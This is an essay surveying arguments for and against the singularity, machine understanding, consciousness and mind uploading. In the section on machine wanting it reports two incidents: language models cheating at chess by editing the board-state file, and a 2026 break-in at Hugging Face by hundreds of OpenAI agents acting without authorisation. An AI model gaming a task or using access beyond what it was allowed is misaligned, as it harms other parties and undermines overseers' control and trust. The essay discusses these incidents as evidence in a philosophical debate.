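1. Suppose that Anna, a mathematician, knows that a system F captures all her reasoning.
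2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. Adding the true statement "Anna is F" keeps it sound. Call the enlarged system F′.
3. Anna therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But Anna is F and knows it, so she can prove only what F′ can. This is a contradiction, so she can't have known that she was F.

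Strictly, this shows only that people can't know which formal system they are. But that would still be awkward for anyone who hopes to discover the program the brain runs. Anna also never has to inspect F.

According to Chalmers, the weak point is Anna's certainty that her own reasoning is sound. He shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if Anna is not a computer. Let G be the sentence "Anna does not believe G". Anna can reason that if she believed G, she would believe both that she believes it and that she doesn't, which is a contradiction. Since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe G, which means that G is true. But now she believes G, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

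This reasoning assumes that Anna can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and notice what she believes, but it applies whether or not she runs a program. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the idea that a formal system captures our reasoning, but Chalmers gets much the same contradiction without that idea. A defender of Penrose could blame one of the other assumptions, but Penrose's own argument relies on them too. Our reasoning may well be sound in some idealised sense, but we can't be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

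Even a successful proof would apply only to computers, not to every possible machine. Penrose inferred that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, and suggested that this physics involves quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers's argument for a singularity allows for machines that use the same physics.

### Complex systems

Another way to rule out machine intelligence is to argue that nobody could ever write down what the machine would have to do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument of a book they published in 2022 and revised in 2025. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks the book's argument into steps, roughly as follows:

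1. The human brain is a complex system. Its parts depend on one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its behaviour changes with context and history.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. No such model of a complex system is possible.
4. So no machine can equal human intelligence, and there will be no singularity.

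The formal support for premise 3 is that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that what happens to one case over time can differ from the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p.

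Machine learning has a related weakness. The usual mathematical guarantees apply only if a program's future data follow the same pattern as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never settles into a fixed pattern, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate for training, and low error in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee is lost, but that doesn't prove impossibility. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code simulate it perfectly. They accept that it is too simple to represent real complex systems, so their conclusion depends on the further claim that nobody can find adequate rules for those systems. Learning can also succeed without a guarantee. People learn from a past that differs from the future, and somehow they cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is this ability to respond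 well without preparation. But they are strict materialists, so on their own view a physical system, the human being, already has it.

Rapaport mainly attacks premise 2. He describes AI as the attempt to learn how much of cognition is computable, which researchers can pursue one ability at a time without copying a brain. He separates simulation, which produces the same outputs by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces the steps in between. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within that range. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers lack. Rapaport adds that people manage with partial models of the world and probably have to, since anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act.

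Rapaport also distinguishes between what cannot be done yet and what can never be done. The book often says that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model complex systems, but its conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, only difficulties with current methods and an appeal to the authority of the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman.

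This criticism is slightly too strict. A permanent practical barrier would stop the singularity as surely as a logical one, so Landgrebe and Smith could drop the comparison with Turing and keep their conclusion. But they would still have to show that the barrier is permanent, and engineers regularly build things they can't model exactly, including steam engines, one of the book's own examples of systems too complex for exact analysis.

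Defenders of AI sometimes answer with physics instead. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle says that a universal computer, possibly a quantum one, can simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- Using it on a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure.
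- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

The first reply is correct. The second is persuasive only if every particle matters, and nobody knows how much detail matters, as the estimates of the brain's computing power showed. The third is wrong. Weather models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but they can produce a realistic spring. Similarly, a simulated person who soon diverged from the original could be just as intelligent.

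### Learning from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be computation, but they claim to prove that training a program on data cannot produce human-like thinking in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies:

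Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- **s** is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
- **A(s)** is the behaviour the program chooses in that situation.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **B_s** contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- **|B_s|/|B|** is the probability of picking a human-like behaviour by luck.
- **ε(n)** is the margin by which the program beats luck. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³.

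This is a very low bar, because the program only has to do slightly better than guessing and Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find it every time.

A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For situations of 100 bits, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. One that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. Every ten extra bits would multiply that time by about a thousand.

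The proof works by connecting Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of a string of bits paired with a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that almost all computer scientists believe have none. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method:

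1. Feed it the examples from the puzzle as if they were human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, the perfect predictor exists. If not, it doesn't.

Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, so it can't exist if the puzzle has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and is at best a "decoy".

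The problem is in step 1, where data from an arbitrary puzzle replace human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof therefore rules out only a learner that works on every source of data a computer could efficiently generate. This worst-case result means that every fast learning method fails on some source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a source. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

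Guerzhoy shows that ignoring the difference leads to false conclusions. Every step of the proof still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

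Human behaviour might include parts that a machine cannot learn from data. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, including encryption, and a good cipher hides the pattern that a learner would look for. But if the data include the person's working, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out the secret key, no person could predict the output either, so a machine's failure to do so would not be evidence that it lacks human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and show that the unlearnable parts matter. It would also have to allow for a learner's built-in assumptions, which can make one kind of data easy to learn and another practically impossible.

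Children learn to talk from examples, and the theorem doesn't rule this out, presumably because children are born with assumptions that suit human language. Engineers may or may not find equally suitable assumptions for machines, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that they will. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, but their theorem doesn't show that it is infeasible.

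### Machine mathematics in 2026

Lucas and Penrose chose mathematics as the area where people have the advantage, so it is a good place to compare their arguments with events. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

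The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch's June revision had addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and, as Epoch disclosed in January 2025, had access to many of its problems. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a model can score well without a valid proof.

New proofs would be stronger evidence. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model that OpenAI credits with solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous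 problem in geometry.

OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so those remain unverified until mathematicians check them. The Navier–Stokes solution should also count as a company's claim until outside experts accept it. Even for the results with Lean proofs, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. But if even a modest share of the 722 are both correct and new, machines can do a good deal of original mathematics.

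These results count against the expectation, natural for anyone who agrees with Penrose, that computers would struggle wherever mathematics takes insight. They could not refute Gödel's theorem, or even Lucas's conclusion. A machine that proved everything mathematicians have ever proved might still have a Gödel sentence that it couldn't prove. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but mathematicians use it anyway. If the only remaining human advantage were an ability to recognise certain Gödel sentences, it would make little difference to science or to Good's loop.

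Landgrebe and Smith make a more testable prediction, that machines will fail on material absent from their training data, and they think uncontaminated tests will show this. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, which found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined and signs that models had been trained on some of the solutions. They sensibly concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their impossibility thesis. But a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so any correct and new proofs among the manuscripts are evidence against their prediction. They could reply that mathematics has strict rules, unlike conversation or politics, and that machines were always likely to do well there. This would protect the thesis, but the thesis would then no longer cover much of the mathematics and programming that goes into designing better AI.

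The manuscripts are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour, since a machine might prove theorems in a way that no person would. Ordinary language models are a better test of van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that existing systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. Suppose that a person might continue a sentence with any of 10 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Guessing would succeed once in 5,000 attempts, and a model that chose an acceptable word only half the time would do 2,500 times better. Current models easily manage that on ordinary text, so the prediction looks false for situations of the length that people have tested. No finite set of test results can contradict the theorem itself, because it concerns every possible source of data and situations of unlimited length.

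## Does intelligence require understanding, a body or feelings?

A program that checks proofs applies rules to symbols, and it would work equally well if the symbols meant nothing. Many critics of the singularity thesis think everything computers do is like this. They argue that intelligence requires understanding, a living body or feelings, and that machines have none of them. Even if they are right, their objection rules out a singularity only if machines need these things to do the work that would produce one.

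### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The book tells him in English which Chinese characters to send back for the ones he receives. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program does what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

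Searle used the argument against Kurzweil in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had written that one could say Deep Blue was thinking when it beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Searle replied by imagining a chess room, in which a man who has never heard of chess looks up strings of symbols in a book, passes other strings back, and wins game after game without knowing that he is playing. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, but in Searle's view its symbols could equally have stood for dance steps.

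Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a thing with the thing itself. A perfect computer model of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to be conscious. He accepted that an artificial brain made of something other than neurons could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a real brain, but he thought that running the right program could not guarantee those powers.

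Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He compared the man in the room to a computer's central processor, only one part of the system. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Dennett had defended it in the same magazine in 1982 as a simple distinction between levels.

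Searle replied that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese either, because it only adds more symbols and, like the man, has no way to get from them to their meanings. In 1980 he had already imagined the man memorising the rule book and working outdoors. The man is then the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two systems, and that one understands Chinese without the other being able to tell.

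In passages that Angelica (2001) posted to a mailing list, Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains understand nothing. A neuron responds to chemicals without understanding what they mean, just as the man follows rules without understanding Chinese. Searle's answer is that we already know brains produce understanding, whether or not their parts understand anything. That is true, but it means that a system can understand even though its parts don't, which is what Kurzweil needed. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether the room understands, but Kurzweil hasn't shown that it does. Our intuitions about a rule book of billions of pages, which would take the man millions of years to follow, are probably unreliable.

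### From minds to performance

Even if Searle is right about everything, Good's ultraintelligent machine could still exist, and it would design better machines by manipulating symbols that meant nothing to it. Searle himself assumes, for the sake of argument, that computers will do everything Kurzweil says they will, but he calls these successes irrelevant to consciousness. He also allows that a pocket calculator is "more intelligent" than he is at arithmetic, in a metaphorical sense that refers only to results, which is the only sense required for the claim about machine performance.

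The Chinese room counts against the performance claim only if one also assumes that a machine without understanding will sooner or later fail. Searle can't assume this, since the man in his room answers every question perfectly. Kurzweil does assume something like it. He wrote in his letter that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't understand language, and he inferred that a machine that passes must understand. A critic could start from the same assumption and predict that machines, lacking understanding, will never pass.

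Turing proposed the usual test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test on four systems in two randomised experiments with separate groups of people. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. If they couldn't tell, they would pick the machine half the time.

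| System | How often participants picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to do the same | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Interrogators were right 27% of the time when the machine was GPT-4.5, so they picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

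ELIZA mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, and nobody thinks it understands them, but it still won nearly a quarter of its games, which shows how lenient the test is. In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that participants accepted real people as human only 66% of the time. Participants judged mainly by style of writing and by social and emotional traits, so many of them weren't really checking for understanding. Those who knew more about language models did better.

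These results don't refute Kurzweil, who was talking about competent questioners. His 2002 bet on when a machine would pass requires the judges to interview each candidate for two hours. But the results do refute the idea that a machine would need a life of its own to chat convincingly about one. The philosopher Susan Schneider gives the likely explanation in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*. Chatbots talk about their inner lives because they have absorbed how people talk about theirs. If so, what a chatbot says about its feelings is very weak evidence that it has any, however many people it convinces.

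### Bodies and situations

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in 1965, expected machines to fail at tasks as well. His reason was the difference between knowing that something is true, which people can usually write down, and knowing how to do something, which they often can't. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver changes gear when the situation calls for it and couldn't state a rule that covers hills, ice and a child near the kerb.

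Dreyfus first attacked AI programs that consisted of facts and rules. He argued that such a program would need rules for deciding which facts matter in a situation, then more rules for deciding when to apply those, and so on without end. People avoid this because they have bodies, needs and habits, and they live in a world they already know their way around. A hungry person, for example, can notice the bread in a kitchen without first reviewing every object there.

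Dreyfus was largely right about those programs, which never acquired common sense. But his argument about rules doesn't apply to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing the rules. He later said that a network would still need something like our bodies and needs in order to generalise as we do. This now looks too strong, at least for conversation. Language models have never been hungry, but they can tell which things in a kitchen matter to a hungry person because they have learned from text by people who have experienced hunger. His claim about bodies is more convincing for physical work such as nursing or plumbing, where much of the skill never gets written down.

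In a 2012 paper, Dreyfus accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", which is to treat early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing, illustrates the fallacy with a monkey that gets slightly nearer to the moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way.

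The comparison of AI researchers to the monkey is more damaging to the claim about machine minds than to the claim about machine performance. A machine that does more intellectual tasks is closer to doing all of them, unless the remaining tasks are of a different kind, as learning on the job may be. But better essays and proofs may be no progress at all towards a machine that has experiences.

Critics of AI have often made the reverse mistake and treated a current failure as a permanent limit. In 1965 Dreyfus ridiculed the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 a newer program, Mac Hack, beat him. He pointed out, correctly, that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, however, did make a prediction. He guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was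 bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could only play chess. Hofstadter had assumed that machines would need general intelligence to play chess because people use it to play, and this kind of inference has failed repeatedly since.

Bishop makes the same type of prediction. He thinks there is a "humanity gap" between minds and computers, so a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. This was true in chess for some years after Deep Blue, but a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, so Bishop's rule may hold for each task only until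 AI overtakes people at it.

### What the advocates leave out

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), Adriana Braga, who studies communication, and Robert Logan, a physicist, object that supporters of the singularity reduce intelligence to logic and calculation. They list nineteen things that this leaves out and trace them all to a sense of self, an idea they take from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. A computer has no self, they argue, so nothing can matter to it. It therefore can't have purposes, and without purposes it has no reason to be curious or to judge anything.

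Their list includes both features that a machine might need to perform well and features that people value for their own sake. Most items involve some of each.

| Features on the list | What they contribute to performance | What people value in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Looking for information that would be useful later | The enjoyment of wondering |
| Imagination, intuition | Finding new ideas, judging without explicit steps | Picturing something in the mind's eye |
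| Purpose, objectives, goals, telos (an inner end) | Steering towards an outcome despite obstacles | Having something to live for |
| Emotions, passion, desires | Setting priorities, predicting what others will do | Love, grief and longing |
| Values, morality, wisdom, judgement, experience | Choosing sensible aims, weighing consequences | Caring about what is right |
| Aesthetics, humour | Preferring elegant solutions, making people laugh | Finding something beautiful or funny |
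| Pleasure, joy | Perhaps nothing that a machine couldn't get another way | The feeling itself |

A machine could have what is in the middle column without what is in the right-hand one. In 2018, for example, OpenAI gave a game-playing program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar scenes. The program explored *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game most earlier programs had played badly, and scored higher than the average human player. It explored as a curious player does, and its behavior can be explained without assuming that it enjoyed exploring.

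Emotion is the hardest case for this division. Braga and Logan cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion. Some still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in ordinary life. This is good evidence that people need emotions to decide well, but much weaker evidence that machines do, because machines may be able to set priorities in some other way.

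Bishop quotes a similar argument about weapons from Human Rights Watch. In it, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to put down their toy guns. A human soldier can recognise her fear, but an autonomous weapon might see an attacker and two armed people. The report cites two researchers who say that a system without emotions couldn't predict other people's emotions from its own. That's true, but it doesn't rule out predicting them in other ways. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still predict what a patient with one will avoid. Whether a weapon could learn to predict emotions reliably enough to be allowed near children is a practical question, and there are good reasons to be pessimistic that have nothing to do with whether it has feelings.

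Braga and Logan also argue that machines can't be creative because logic only restates what its assumptions already contain. They note that Greek mathematicians, who excelled at logic, never came up with zero, while Hindu mathematicians introduced it as a practical way to record a gap. But a computer's output isn't all logical deduction just because its circuits obey logic, any more than a poem is chemistry because the poet's neurons obey chemistry. A language model picks its words partly at random, and it can produce a bad idea as easily as a good one. If OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts prove correct, machines can already be creative within existing mathematics, though that is far short of inventing relativity, the example Braga and Logan prefer.

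The introduction to the collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020) gives an example of what people contribute. A gravitational-wave detector in Washington State picked up what looked like the merger of two neutron stars, but software had thrown out the matching signal from a second detector in Louisiana because of a glitch. The scientist Reed Essick checked the data by hand and found the signal. The introduction concludes from this that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence. The example shows that it was a mistake to rely on that software, but one software failure is far too little evidence for a claim about all future AI.

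They admit that their list is subjective, and say that comparing human and machine intelligence is like comparing apples and oranges. If so, they can't also say that machines will always be less intelligent. Their real worry may be, like Lanier's, that people will lower their idea of intelligence until machines meet it. The right-hand column of the table gives this some support, since most people would not want to lose what it lists even if machines did all their work. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the point in *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, which he wrote just after his third child was born. A newborn can do almost nothing, and nobody values her less for it. Hoel therefore accepts that language models are intelligent but denies that they are conscious.

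### Could a computer be conscious?

Bishop has tried to prove that it couldn't, in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies":

1. Suppose that a robot feels pain because its computer runs a certain program. During the pain, the computer passes through a series of states, say 3, 7 and 2.
2. A stone warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, say 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees.
3. We can write a table that matches 20.1 to 3, 20.2 to 7 and 20.3 to 2. By this table, the stone has gone through the same computation as the robot.
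4. If the computation was enough to produce pain in the robot, it was enough to produce pain in the stone. Similar tables exist for every possible experience and almost every object, so stones and teacups are full of feelings.
5. That is absurd, so running a program can't be enough to produce pain.

Chalmers and others object to step 3. If the robot had received a different signal, its computer would have gone through different states, but the stone would have warmed up in the same way. The table describes one run after the event, while a program also determines what would have happened with other signals. Bishop answers that things that didn't happen can't affect what the robot felt. If engineers removed the parts of the program that this run never used, the same physical events would take place.

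This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends only on the sequence of states, but a less serious one for those who think it depends on how the states cause one another. In the robot, state 3 helps cause state 7, whereas the stone's temperatures match those numbers only because someone wrote the table. Bishop also assumes that conscious stones are absurd, but some philosophers accept panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of experience.

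In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. One of his reasons, which the forum post *only what is alive can be conscious* discusses, is that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. Keeping the two apart takes a lot of energy, and evolution had no reason to make brains interchangeable. Another reason is that an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, while a brain depends on processes that have to happen at the right moment.

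The point about time counts against strict computationalism, because it is hard to believe that a computer taking one step every million years could be in the middle of a toothache. But if timing matters, engineers can build machines with the right timing, so this alone doesn't show that consciousness requires life. The Good Determinist (2026) raises a similar doubt in *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*. Living things regulate and maintain themselves, but it isn't obvious that only biological material can do this.

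Taylor Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI models, argues more categorically in *AIs are not people* (2026) that AI can never be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, because people can copy, reset and repeat it, whereas living things change irreversibly. This difference seems irrelevant to consciousness. If doctors could wipe a patient's memory of a painful operation and restore her earlier state exactly, she would still have felt the pain.

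Giving a computer a body might not satisfy these critics. Bishop discusses robots that scientists control with living brain cells, and mice whose movements they trigger by shining light on particular neurons. Both have bodies and nerve cells, but their movements don't arise from the needs of the cells or the animal. He thinks meaning depends on movements arising from such needs, so putting a chatbot inside a robot wouldn't give its words meaning. Schneider, by contrast, considers living human neurons grown on a chip a more pressing case of possible consciousness than today's chatbots, even though these systems are far simpler than a mouse's brain. This suggests that a system could be a better candidate for consciousness while being much worse at every task.

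None of this sets a limit on what machines can do. Schneider says that a superintelligence could be "experientially empty", and Seth's argument, if sound, would show that an AI researcher made of silicon had no experiences, but not that it was bad at research. Whether machines have experiences still matters a great deal for other reasons. Schneider warns that people could cause suffering on an industrial scale if they fail to notice that the machines they build can suffer.

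### Do machines have to want anything?

Wanting may connect the mind claim to the performance claim, because a system that wanted nothing might never do anything on its own. Bishop asks why a robot that can't form its own goals would try to subjugate people, unless an engineer had programmed it to. In *Machine wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that wants are physical events and that no chain of pure logic can end in one, so a pure-logic machine will never be goal-directed. This is true of a program written on paper, but a running computer is a physical object and can turn on a motor, just as a hungry animal can move a leg.

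Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, define wanting by behaviour. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, on the same website, compares a thermostat with a wasp, which can deal with a much wider range of problems and may learn from experience.

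The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu attacked this definition as a retreat in an essay for The Hinternet. In his view, writers like Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems will develop malign intentions, which only something with a mind can have, and then say that it doesn't matter whether the systems have minds. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win is "between you and your dictionary." Smith-Ruiu replies that it "matters predictively" whether AI wants anything, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines become conscious.

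Stockfish is a good example for both sides. You can predict that it will beat you without deciding whether it wants to. But a person who badly wanted to win might also distract you or move a piece while you were out of the room. Stockfish will never do that, so it would be wrong to infer from "it wants to win" that it will do whatever it takes. Smith-Ruiu is therefore right that the word "wants" suggests predictions that the behaviour doesn't support, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to justify those predictions separately.

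That doesn't mean consciousness makes the difference. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some of them changed the file that stored the position of the pieces. These models could cheat because they could edit files and had learned to solve problems by whatever method worked. Researchers discovered the cheating by watching the models, and would have learned little more from knowing whether the models felt any desire to win.

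The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious case, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack another company. METR found that about 700 of them took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. They got around obstacles and shared what they learned, so they "wanted" something by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. This counts against Bishop's suggestion that only explicit programming could make a machine pursue a harmful aim. The aim was narrow, though. It probably came from the agents' training and the task, and nothing about it suggests hatred of people or a wish to live.

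Riemer and Peter think that people who see an awakening in such incidents have fallen for "anthropomorphic seduction", the illusion that a system that talks like us has a mind like ours. In remarks quoted by The Week, they say that the break-in reveals "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI, not an emerging superintelligence. They are right about who was responsible, and the incident is no evidence of a mind. But a security failure doesn't rule out that the system was pursuing a goal, and developers still need to know that systems that pursue goals can exploit weak security.

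In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett argued that the singularity distracts from the real danger, that people will give authority to systems that are competent at one thing and clueless about almost everything else. Each step makes sense at the time. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. People then credit the program with understanding it doesn't have, use it for tasks it was never meant to do, and gradually lose the skills they would need to notice its mistakes. Dennett also thought that such systems are powerful partly because they have no worries or loyalties to distract them, so a lack of feelings can improve performance.

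Bishop calls a related danger "artificial stupidity". In 2011 two sellers on Amazon let programs set the price of a biology book called *The Making of a Fly*. One program always charged slightly less than its rival, and the other always charged about 27% more, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The price eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Neither program had a mind or any unusual ability, and a person glancing at the page would have seen that something was wrong.

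The agents at Hugging Face don't fit Dennett's warning very well. They were good at what they did, and nobody had authorised them to do it. Language models are also much less clueless than the systems he had in mind in 2015. His warning applies better to ordinary uses of AI, such as a hospital that stops training its doctors to make diagnoses because its software has been right for years. That could harm patients even without a singularity, whether or not the software is conscious.

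## Would a person survive being copied into a machine?

Moving a mind from a brain to a computer is usually called uploading. Even if the uploaded mind were conscious, it might be a new person. This possibility doesn't affect Good's argument, but it matters for Kurzweil's hope that people will keep up with machines by merging with them. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the idea to Moravec. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees that people would probably have to give up their biological core in the long run. But uploading would not help people keep up if they died in the process.

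### People as patterns

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern, not particular matter. In *Who am I + What am I* he writes that the matter in his body changes completely within a month, while its organisation changes only slowly. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. If he is the pattern, replacing his neurons with silicon is only another change of material.

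Kurzweil exaggerates how much of the brain's material is replaced. Most neurons in the human cortex date from around birth and keep largely the same DNA for life. The brain does constantly replace many of its other molecules, and nobody thinks this kills us. But surviving partial replacement doesn't show that a person could survive having everything replaced or being moved to a completely different material.

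Survival also cannot require keeping exactly the same pattern. A man of seventy is the same person he was at seven, even though his pattern has changed greatly. A copy made this morning would resemble him far more closely than that boy did, yet it may not be him. Kurzweil allows for change over a lifetime by saying that his pattern changes in a continuum from his past self. His critics dispute whether a copy continues the original in the right way.

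### The copy and the original

Suppose a clinic scans Dave's brain overnight without harming it and starts a copy on a computer. Chalmers calls the two BioDave and DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and expect to go home to his house. If Dave were both of them, they would be one person, because two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other. But they are plainly two people, and they soon have different experiences. So Dave is at most one of them, and BioDave, who has Dave's brain and body, has the better claim to be Dave.

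DigiDave, the machine copy of Dave, may be exactly like Dave without being Dave. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin identical to him down to the last molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even if the twin comforted his friends.

Suppose the clinic destroys the brain as it scans, freezing it and recording it slice by slice. Many people expect this to be the first workable method, although nobody can yet do it for a human brain. DigiDave is the same as in the first case, so if he wasn't Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn him into Dave. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, concludes that destructive uploading is suicide, or murder if someone else arranges it. Schneider told Nautilus the same about Kurzweil's plans. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil himself imagines hearing one morning that a copy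 of him is running and that nobody needs his old body any more, and he admits that he might object.

One response is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. DigiDave is then Dave if BioDave is dead, but not if he is alive. This is the answer uploaders want, but it strangely implies that DigiDave would not be Dave if a technician forgot to destroy the old brain, even though nothing about DigiDave himself would be different.

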